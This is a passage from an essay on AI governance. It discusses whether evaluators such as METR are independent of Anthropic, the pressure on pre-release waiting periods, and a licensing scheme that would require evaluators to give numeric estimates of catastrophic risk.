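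Evaluators may not be independent enough to use their access well. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. A law could fix the lack of authority, and a framework that Anthropic proposed earlier would assign evaluators to companies so that no company could choose a lenient one. The social ties are harder to avoid, because few people outside the field know enough to do the work.

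Commercial pressure also affects companies' own rules. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period, which Amodei says may lengthen, but he recommends 60 to 90 days for legislation. The Straits Times describes the shorter period as a sign of investor pressure. A legal minimum would also bind competitors, which would remove much of the reason for choosing a short waiting period.

Licensing also leaves open how much danger is too much. An evaluator who calls a risk "low" is judging both how likely a catastrophe is and how much risk the public should accept, but voters have authorised her to judge only the first. A licensing system could borrow futarchy's separation of these two judgments. A legislature could write its limit into the licensing law, require evaluators and panels to state their estimates as percentages, and publish the range along with the median. If the evidence were as thin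 as Jurkovic and colleagues found it, the evaluators would have to say whether it could support a figure below 0.5 percent, and the agency could not license the model until the evidence supported such a figure.
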